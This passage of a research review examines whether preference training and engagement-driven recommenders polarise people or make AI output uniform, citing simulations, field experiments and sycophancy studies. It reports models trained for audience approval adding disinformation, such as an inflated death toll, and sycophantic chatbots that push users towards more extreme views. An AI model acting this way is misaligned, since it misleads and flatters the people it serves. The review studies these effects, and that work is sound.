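3. Every model moves towards the average feedback of the users who picked it, f, while a second force pulls it back towards the centre:

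new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here η is the model's responsiveness to feedback and λ is the strength of regularisation, the pull towards the centre. In the main simulation, η is 0.05, λ is 0.01 and α is 4.

Suppose the four models' positions average zero and one of them stands at 0.10. With α at 4, it attracts a more right-leaning audience, whose average position is about 0.16. Feedback moves the model 0.003 to the right and regularisation moves it 0.001 back, so it ends the round further from zero, at 0.102. With α at 2, its audience is more mixed and averages only about 0.08, so feedback and regularisation both move the model towards zero, to about 0.098.

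A rough calculation from these equations puts the turning point at an α of about 3. It rises to nearly 4 if η has the value estimated for weaker training, and to almost 5 if λ is 0.05 instead of 0.01. Differences therefore grow when users care enough about political fit and models respond strongly enough to feedback relative to the pull towards the centre.

The companion experiment cannot show which side of the turning point real users are on. The same gap in choices could mean that people react strongly to models they see as nearly alike, or weakly to models they see as far apart. Depending on how far apart users are assumed to see the models, the 10.3-point gap gives an α of 1.03 or 2.07, and the 19.9-point gap gives 2.02 or 4.03. Only 4.03, which is close to the value used in the main simulation, is above the turning point of 3. If users also return to their previous model as often as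 the participants did, the turning point falls to roughly 1.8, and three of the four values exceed it. But some participants may have returned because the model suited their politics, in which case adding a separate habit of returning counts that influence twice.

In the main simulation, models that started slightly to the left or right usually kept their order as they moved apart, with a correlation of 0.974 between their initial and final positions. The divergence largely disappeared when users chose models as before but their feedback was shuffled among the models. The same happened when every model received the same pooled feedback. Users sorting themselves among models was therefore not enough to cause the divergence unless each model also learned from its own audience.

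The simulation leaves out price, quality and advertising, and a round does not correspond to any particular length of time. It also assumes that people would respond to the differences this kind of training produces, and this condition still lacks direct evidence. Törnberg and colleagues suggest testing it directly by having people choose between the two trained copies without knowing which is which.

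Commercial models can already give very different political answers. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports a study by the research studio Convovo, which asked models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97%. The study used the developers' APIs and told the models not to hedge, whereas the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined the same request. The two models searched for different issues and relied on different websites, so the results do not show that user feedback caused the difference.

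### Division inside a single model

A developer could try to keep everyone on one model by personalising its answers. This might reduce the pressure for separate models to diverge, but Democrats and Republicans could still receive different answers.

Törnberg and colleagues trained single models on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, stating the user's party in every example. They asked each model the same 160 test questions on behalf of a Democrat and a Republican. Mistral changed its answer on 19–24% of the questions, depending on the prompt format, and its answers moved towards the stated party on average. Qwen changed its answer on only 3–4%, with almost no political direction, and GPT-OSS was inconsistent. Mistral had diverged least between copies but adapted most to the individual user, while Qwen had done the opposite. This might mean that divergence between copies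 and adaptation to users can substitute for each other, but the researchers trained each model only once, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

There is better evidence that existing models adapt to political cues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), links models' typically left-leaning answers to political questionnaires with sycophancy towards whoever the model infers is asking. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the effects of several facts a user might mention about themselves and found that a stated ideology had the largest effect on answers in every model it analysed.

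Users don't have to state their politics. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, Princeton University's Algorithms+Elections Project (2026) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states just before the 2026 midterm elections. Each user asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the political slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without being told which answers were personalised.

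With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. The shift is small and the results are preliminary. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. A user who saw only their own answers would have had little chance of noticing it. Such answers may also reach few people, since Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports that 8% of US adults had used chatbots to get information about the 2026 elections.

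### Models tuned to win an audience

Feedback can also change how honest or divisive a model is, even when every model faces the same audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to win approval with sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the facts they received.

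For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two competing messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played twenty simulated people with different biographies, who read both messages, explained their reactions and picked one. In the simpler form of training, the model learned to imitate the message the majority preferred. In the other, called "text feedback", it also learned to predict what the simulated people had thought of each message.

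El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles per setting. A second model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for harmful content. With text feedback, the trained models won more than half of the contests in every setting:

| Setting | Qwen's win rate | Llama's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 53.0% | 54.9% |
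| Social media | 57.5% | 52.4% |

Most kinds of harmful content also became more common. The next table shows the share of messages with each problem before and after training.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
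| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

In one campaign statement, the original model described a candidate as a "defender of our Constitution". After training, it wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". In a post about a bombing, the model with text feedback raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80. These models had instructions to be accurate, but their training rewarded only the audience's approval. A false detail that pleases the audience therefore counts as a success, so an operator who wanted both approval and accuracy would have to check accuracy separately.

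The relative increases sound more alarming than the absolute rates. El and Zou report a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation for Qwen, from about 17 to 49 posts out of 1,024. Llama's social media disinformation fell. The paper's abstract also combines results from different models, placing Llama's 4.9-point gain in elections beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in campaign disinformation, which came from the simpler form of training.

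The result depends partly on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, education, income and similar traits instead of biographies, misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric still increased for both models under both forms of training, but the other three problems did not rise consistently. The check for campaign disinformation was also narrow, flagging numbers missing from the candidate's biography, whether or not they were true.

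Real audiences might reward made-up claims less than GPT-4o-mini did. It had to judge the messages as they stood, whereas customers and voters can look up a claim and punish a seller or candidate who made it up. El and Zou therefore recommend repeating the experiment with real people. Some developers also restrict this kind of training. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted El and Zou's sales and social media tasks for GPT-4o-mini but rejected the election task as unsafe.

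## Do algorithms and chatbots make their users more polarised?

El and Zou's experiment used simulated people, so it couldn't show whether models change their audiences. Researchers have studied this effect in real people mainly on social media, where recommenders, like Mark's program in Korinek and Balwit's example, usually learn from clicks, views and other signs of engagement.

### How a feed could divide its users

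Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that a recommender can predict people's behaviour very accurately and still work against them. She calls this "functional misalignment", a mismatch between the behaviour a system learns to predict and the human goals that behaviour is supposed to reveal. She attributes it to feedback loops, collective effects and learning from quick reactions.

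Quick reactions, such as anger or envy, are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes them easier to predict. A program that learns from clicks therefore learns mostly about quick reactions. A user might click on several insulting posts about the other party each day, yet say, if asked, that she would rather see fewer. The recommender learns from her clicks and never receives that opinion.

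The feed influences what people do next, and their behaviour becomes new training data, creating a feedback loop. Lerman illustrates this with MusicLab, an experiment in which participants saw songs by unknown artists ranked by earlier downloads. Songs with a few early downloads moved up the list and attracted more. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings and had little to do with its quality.

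Such systems have collective effects when millions of people use them. If a feed favours anger at political opponents, people learn that angry posts get a response and write more of them. Lerman is mainly concerned with affective polarisation, although she expects hostility to eventually push opinions apart. She sees misinformation and echo chambers largely as symptoms of this hostility.

Lerman's paper is conceptual and presents no new data. It combines findings about separate steps, and the whole chain may not hold even if each step is plausible. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses a simulation to show how a recommender can increase engagement while reducing welfare. Users play a game with their neighbours in a network, and each can cooperate or cheat. Users try to replace neighbours who cheat, and the recommender suggests new ones. If engagement means the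 number of replacements, a recommender can increase it by suggesting more cheats, because dissatisfied users keep coming back. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually, but not always, left the simulated society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation.

Some experimental evidence also supports the claim that algorithms polarise users. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) found in a controlled experiment that combining rewards for engagement with personalised rankings increased audience polarisation and the consumption of ideologically extreme material. This comes close to testing whether single-principal training causes polarisation. However, people can read more of this material without adopting its views, and a controlled experiment is much simpler than a commercial feed.

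### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

The largest field experiments took place around the 2020 US presidential election, when academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), studied 23,377 Facebook users for three months. The researchers lowered the feed ranking of posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These posts made up 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

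The researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes they had specified in advance, including both main forms of polarisation (affective polarisation and ideological extremity). They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each outcome. A shift of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

The experiment changed people's feeds less than one might infer from these figures. Most of the replacement posts came from politically neutral sources, and contact with the other side rose only modestly. Users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median US user saw to begin with. The recommender kept its usual objective, so the experiment tested whether like-minded content causes polarisation, not whether training on engagement does.

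Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, came closer to testing the effect of the training by removing the trained ranking. For three months, some users of Facebook and Instagram saw the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms, but neither issue polarisation nor affective polarisation changed significantly. The chronological feed contained more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms but fewer uvicil posts on Facebook, so some of its effects may have cancelled out. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that another experiment from the collaboration reduced reshared posts, which did not change political attitudes either.

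### Switching X's algorithm on and off

These experiments weakened or removed an algorithm that people were already using. If the algorithm's main effect comes early and then lasts, removing it will change little. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) therefore tested switching the algorithm on as well as off. In 2023, X let users choose between a "For you" feed selected by its algorithm and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the study, 1,206 of these users had used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

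The table shows the effect of switching compared with staying on the original feed, in standard deviations. Positive values for policy and news attitudes mean more conservative views or, on Ukraine, more pro-Kremlin views.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
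| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

In the raw data, about 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations, and favoured conservative posts over liberal ones. Some users began to follow conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Users who switched the algorithm off generally kept following the same accounts, which could explain why their views did not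 change back.

This explanation would also fit the results from Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues mention a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarised. Deactivation removes the accounts people follow as well as the algorithm. But people who had chosen X's chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways the researchers did not measure, such as having a stronger desire for control. Weighting the two groups to match on age, education and other recorded traits did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and off, but it could not adjust for traits that were not recorded.

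If everyone moves right by the same amount, the parties stay equally far apart, so a shift to the right is not necessarily ideological polarisation. In this experiment, the shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This would push Republicans and Democrats further apart, but Gauthier and colleagues warn that the sample was too small to test differences between these groups reliably.

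The absence of any effect on affective polarisation is clearer, at least over seven weeks. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) altered affective polarisation in a ten-day experiment on X by moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down the feed, as reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

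The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the best evidence here that a working recommender can change political opinions. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training for engagement. Posts selected by the algorithm had almost five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if it were trained for engagement. But the researchers compared X's entire algorithm with a chronological feed, so they could not separate the effect of training for engagement from the effects of the algorithm's other features.

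### Chatbots that agree with their users

A chatbot can reinforce a belief by producing supporting arguments on request, without a feed of other people's posts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) traces chatbots' agreeableness partly to reinforcement learning from human feedback, and argues that agreeable answers can make people more confident in what they already suspect.

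This can happen even to someone who reasons carefully. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a user thinks a policy has a 60% chance of working. A chatbot gives her three independent supporting facts, each twice as likely to turn up if the policy works as if it doesn't. If she treats them as a fair sample, her confidence should rise to 92%. But if the chatbot picked them to please her, and would have found three whether or not the policy works, they are no evidence and she should stay at 60%.

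*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophantic chatbots affect political attitudes. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with an ordinary version, one with a version told to affirm their views and one with a version told to challenge them. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

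The agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the reverse. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that agreement increased extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points, while disagreement reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

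In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the user's view, while others only affirmed or challenged it. People who received facts supporting their view ended up more extreme than those who received facts against it. Without facts, there was no such difference between people whose views were affirmed and those whose views were challenged. The selection of facts therefore seems to affect people's opinions more than flattery does. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

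These experiments measured extremity of opinion, which is closer to ideological than to affective polarisation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied relations between people more directly, although in personal rather than political disputes. Eleven AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single interaction with a sycophantic model affected how they approached a conflict. Iyer's summary of an earlier version of the work reports that participants became more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

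Rathje and colleagues used written instructions, rather than single-principal training, to make the chatbots in their experiments agreeable. The version without those instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Their results show what a more sycophantic chatbot could do, but leave open whether training on preference feedback makes commercial chatbots sycophantic enough to do it.

### Advice that brings choices closer together

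An experiment with a wider range of questions found that ordinary chatbots can reduce differences. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,510 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026). Participants decided, for example, how much money to give a stranger, how to invest, or whether to support a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. They first said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes before deciding.

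Conlon and Schwardmann defined polarisation as the difference between the average choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, this gap was 1.03 standard deviations. A conversation with an ordinary chatbot reduced it by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated effect was a smaller gap in 25 of the 30 tasks. By contrast, 82.3% of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

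The chatbot was still sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning. In another group of conversations, the researchers told it to help users feel confident in that leaning, which raised the share to 77%. The gap then shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. More sycophancy therefore left users' choices further apart than the ordinary chatbot did, but only enough to cancel the ordinary chatbot's narrowing of the gap.

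Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that even a biased answer can include something the user had overlooked. In the earlier example, suppose the chatbot gives the user three supporting facts and two opposing ones, all of equal strength. If her 60% confidence already reflected the supporting facts, only the opposing ones are new, and her confidence should fall to 27%. The experiment offers some support for this explanation, because the ordinary chatbot also made people's answers more accurate on tasks with a correct solution. People also became more certain of their choices, even as their differences shrank.

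The direction of the reduction is more certain than its size. Three tasks offered only two options, and on such tasks a person who starts on one side can move only towards the other. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' stated confidence in each option, the overall reduction fell from about 0.21 to 0.13 standard deviations. Most of the tasks also had little to do with politics, and the groups consisted of people with different initial leanings, not members of different parties. The experiment therefore did not measure affective polarisation or the ideological distance between parties.

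This may help explain why the sycophantic chatbots had a stronger effect in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. Many people have already heard arguments on both sides of abortion or gun control, so an ordinary chatbot has less new information to offer than it would on an unfamiliar investment or tax problem, where one overlooked consideration can change a decision. Still, neither study found that an ordinary chatbot made people's positions significantly more extreme on average.

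The two studies' findings about what users like also seem to conflict, but they concern different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged them. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Users may like some agreement but dislike too much. If so, training on their feedback would favour moderately agreeable replies without making chatbots ever more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend in sycophancy when they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models.

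The comparison between talking to a chatbot and deciding alone did test commercially trained models, but it could not isolate the effect of preference feedback because they had also learned from large amounts of text and other kinds of training. Testing that effect would require two versions of a model that differ only in preference feedback, each talking to real users.

### From individual users to a whole population

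The field experiments compared people whose feeds differed, but those people still lived in the same society. A user with a chronological feed meets colleagues who use the algorithmic one and votes for politicians who write for it. A simple equation separates the two influences:

y = a + b·x + c·X

Here y is a person's hostility towards the other party, and a is what it would be without the algorithm. The variable x is 1 if the person's own feed uses the algorithm and 0 if it doesn't, and X is the share of the population whose feeds use it. The coefficient b measures the effect of a person's own feed, and c the effect of living among others who use the algorithm.

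Suppose b is 0, c is 10 points on a feeling thermometer, and almost everyone uses the algorithm. An experiment that switches it off for a few thousand people will show no effect, because X hardly changes and c·X is the same for both groups. But switching it off for everyone would reduce hostility by 10 points. In Nyhan and colleagues' study, the participants made up about one in 10,000 of Facebook's monthly US users. Such a comparison does not measure the shared effect, just as users' preference feedback did not measure the shared loss in the example of 1,000 chatbot users.

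A small effect on individuals could also build up slowly. Nyhan and colleagues ruled out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations over three months, but could have missed one of 0.02. If the effect grew by 0.02 every three months and none of it faded, it would reach 0.8 after ten years, a large change. If half of the accumulated effect faded every three months, the total would never exceed 0.04. An experiment lasting a few weeks or months cannot distinguish these cases.

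None of this is evidence that a hidden effect exists. The value of c could be zero, or negative if the algorithm exposed people to a greater variety of views through their friends. The argument about slow accumulation applies equally to a small reduction in polarisation. Anyone who cites it after every null result needs separate evidence that c is positive or that small effects accumulate, because otherwise no experiment on individuals could count against the claim. The growth of affective polarisation in the United States over the past two decades doesn't provide that evidence by itself, since much else changed in those years.

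Simulations can show that a population effect is possible. But Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues (2026) caution in *Social Physics* that simulations of interacting people in economics can reproduce the same overall pattern with many different settings. A simulation, including Törnberg and colleagues' spiral, could therefore match the rise in polarisation without containing its actual cause.

More direct evidence would come from changing the algorithm for whole communities and comparing them with others that kept it. Researchers would need many communities, because MusicLab showed that identical settings can produce very different outcomes by chance. They would also need to follow the communities long enough to see whether small changes add up or fade. The evidence on chatbots is much further from this standard than the evidence on feeds, because it comes mostly from single conversations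 lasting a few minutes.

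## Does preference training make AI output and human work more alike?

Homogenisation is easier to measure than polarisation, because researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times and see how much the replies vary. Its causes are harder to establish. Models may give similar replies because raters preferred them, because the models learned from the same texts, or because people ask for the same things in the same words. Even if models' replies are alike, the people who use them may not produce similar work.

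### How tuning can enlarge a small majority

Suppose 60% of raters choose reply A over reply B with probability 0.9, and the other 40% choose it with probability 0.1. A then wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of comparisons. The reward model has to score A about 0.32 points above B to reproduce that figure.

As in the earlier example of 100 raters, tuning enlarges the majority's share when β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is low. If the starting model gives A half the time, the tuned model gives A 58% of the time when β is 1 and 96% when β is 0.1. Two users who ask the same question would get the same reply 51% of the time when β is 1 and 93% when β is 0.1.

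Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the starting model matters too. Tuning with β at 1 raises A's share of replies from 80% to 85% if the starting model already favours A, but only from 20% to 26% if it doesn't, even though A won most of the comparisons. With no penalty for drifting from the starting model, a reply that wins 51% of comparisons would displace the other completely.

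Xiao and colleagues found that lopsided starting points were common in practice. In pairs of replies from a starting version of Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one reply nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They then added a bonus for variety to the tuning formula, which in theory makes the tuned model match the reward model's split. With β at 1, this reduced the average mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 (0 is a perfect match), but the replies became more than twice as long and scored worse on a standard measure of fluency.

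Tuning can reduce variety even when raters don't disagree about anything important. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes earlier research that traced the narrowing of models' writing partly to raters' preference for familiar text. Suppose two replies are equally good, but the more familiar one wins 55% of comparisons. If the model gave the two replies equally often before tuning and β is 0.1, the tuned model would give the familiar reply 88% of the time.

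### The "Artificial Hivemind"

*Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), is the most prominent study of similarity between models. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to chatbots, such as requests for slogans, stories or ideas. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these questions and reported detailed results for 25 models. Each model answered each question 50 times, with settings that allowed a lot of randomness.

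The researchers turned the replies into embeddings and measured their similarity. For 79% of the combinations of model and question, the average similarity between a model's own replies was above 0.8. Replies to unrelated questions typically scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

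In the study's best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the 1,250 replies formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. They warned that repeated exposure to such uniform replies could make people's thinking more alike and push aside less dominant cultural traditions. But they did not establish why the models gave similar replies, and named training data, alignment and memorisation among the possible causes.

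They also tested reward models for a weakness. For some of the questions, 25 people rated each reply, which showed where several replies were about equally good and where people disagreed. In both cases, reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely. If a reward model scores one of two equally good replies higher, tuning can favour that reply for no good reason. But the weaker match is hard to interpret. Human ratings differ less among replies of similar quality, so the match would weaken even if the reward model's errors were no larger than usual.

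### A stricter comparison

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A language model then read the 750 replies and recorded what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Many other comparisons appeared less often. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies offered several metaphors.

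The replies therefore had one dominant idea and a long tail of others, rather than two clusters. The same was true of 2,150 replies from the original study, where the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. This correction makes the example look more uniform, since one dominant idea leaves less variety than two equally common ones. But time was an unusually favourable case for the Hivemind claim. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, including love, travel and food, time was among the least varied.

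More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues object that replies to unrelated questions make a poor baseline, because any two replies to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. A fairer comparison would use replies to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified such pairs in the original data in two ways, by asking a language model to label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings.

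| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | about 0.11 | about 0.05% |
| Same question, different ideas (labels) | 0.703 | 20% |
| Same question, different ideas (clusters) | 0.723 | 32% |

In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of replies to the same question had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. An effect therefore remains after this stricter comparison, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggested.

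The study by Jiang and colleagues also had no human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so models that do so may be imitating human writing accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies to three questions from crowdworkers, but did not use the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Finally, they argued that developers do not need to change how they train models to restore variety. They tried five new wordings of the request, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies that a language model could classify. The evidence for new ideas was weaker, because the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly and 39–45%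 of the replies had no clear idea to label, compared with 20% before. The researchers did not test whether the metaphors were good.

### Comparing models with people

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared 23 models with people in 13 languages. Replies from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, while replies by different people to the same prompts averaged 0.657. This comparison favours finding more variety among people, since it sets repeated replies from one model against replies from about three different people. But replies from most pairs of different models were also more alike than those from different people. The main exception was Basque, in which the human replies were more similar.

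Part of this gap could reflect style, because people's writing varies in length, tone and grammar as well as in ideas. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that partly addresses this. On standard creativity tests, models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after allowing for differences in the answers' structure. The similarity among models' answers is therefore unlikely to be only a faithful copy of human habits, although how much more alike they are than people's remains uncertain.

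*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared models' replies with what people want to read. The study surveyed 15,000 people, using national samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests and chose between four replies to each. Two of the replies represented opposite values and a third balanced them. For example, one reply to a person struggling with a loss might offer religious comfort and another secular advice.

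The researchers scored people's choices on two scales from international research on values. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security to individual self-expression. In every country, people's scores varied widely on both scales. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the region the models covered. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some shifted towards traditional and security values in Hindi.

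The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch somewhat. Each person's scores came from few choices, so chance would make people's scores differ even if everyone had the same values, whereas each model's scores were averaged over all the requests. A GPT-4o judge also classified the models' replies, and it was right on 80–91% of replies with known labels. Neither problem would easily explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

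This uniformity makes preference training harder, because raters can choose only between the replies they see. Among sets of four ordinary replies from the same model, on average only 15% included a reply reflecting traditional values, and 30% included one reflecting security values. If every reply a rater sees is secular, she can't show that she would have preferred a religious one. Zhang and colleagues found that several training methods struggled to learn such preferences even from an existing dataset with replies from 21 models.

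When Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four replies at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a reply reflecting security values rose from 30% to 53%. Training on these sets worked much better than training on separately sampled replies from all 21 models. They then used the technique to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the five countries. Their results suggest that some uniformity arises before any rater makes a choice, and that models can produce the missing kinds of reply when asked.

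### Separating preference training from other causes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared successive versions of the same model in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* to find out when models lose variety. They used Olmo 3, whose developers publish the model after each stage of training. Its "Think" and "Instruct" versions both learned to imitate examples, then went through preference training and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. They took 16 replies to each prompt on 15 kinds of task and measured the average distance between the replies' embeddings.

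The table shows how much each stage changed this distance, as a percentage of the distance before the first stage.

| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Preference training thus accounted for very little of the loss in Think and about a third of it in Instruct, probably because the two versions had imitated different examples. Think learned from the written reasoning of only two other AI models, so it had little variety left for preference training to remove. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model but then learned from a broader set of sources, which restored some variety, and preference training then removed much of it.

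This may also explain why studies disagree about the cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which learning from examples preserved variety but direct preference optimisation reduced it. Both findings can be right if the models learned from different examples. However, Karouzos and colleagues studied only one family of fairly small models, and a GPT model judged some of the preference pairs for Instruct. Their results are therefore better evidence about preference training as a technique than about the effect of human raters' tastes.

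Some of the loss of variety was desirable because it came from removing wrong answers. On one set of programming problems, this accounted for more than 90% of the drop, and the rest came from correct answers becoming more alike. But on a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop came from correct answers becoming more alike. A third version of Olmo 3, which skipped both imitation and preference training, kept 93% of the original variety, but its variants solved only 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

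Stories show the conflict between individual and collective benefit more clearly. The original model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, while those of Think and Instruct were as varied as 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred Think and Instruct's stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. A user who wants one good story is better off with a trained model, even though many users will receive similar stories.

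Preference training also does not fully explain why different companies' models are similar. It could make them alike if their raters had similar tastes, but developers also train models on much of the same text and on one another's output. For example, the Think version of Olmo 3 learned to imitate models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the Instruct version also learned from several of OpenAI's. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared or AI-generated data may be responsible, and propose testing models before they have learned to follow instructions. If those models were already as similar as the finished ones, preference training could not be the main cause.

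### People who write and create with AI

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had people write short stories, some with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another, so the help could benefit individual writers while reducing variety across the group.

Suppose that writers without AI choose at random from 20 equally common plots. Two writers will pick the same plot 5% of the time. If a chatbot then recommends one of these plots to everybody, and 40% of writers accept it while the others choose as before, two writers will share a plot about 20% of the time. If the recommended plot is better than average, the average story also improves, so a reader who sees only one story has no reason to complain.

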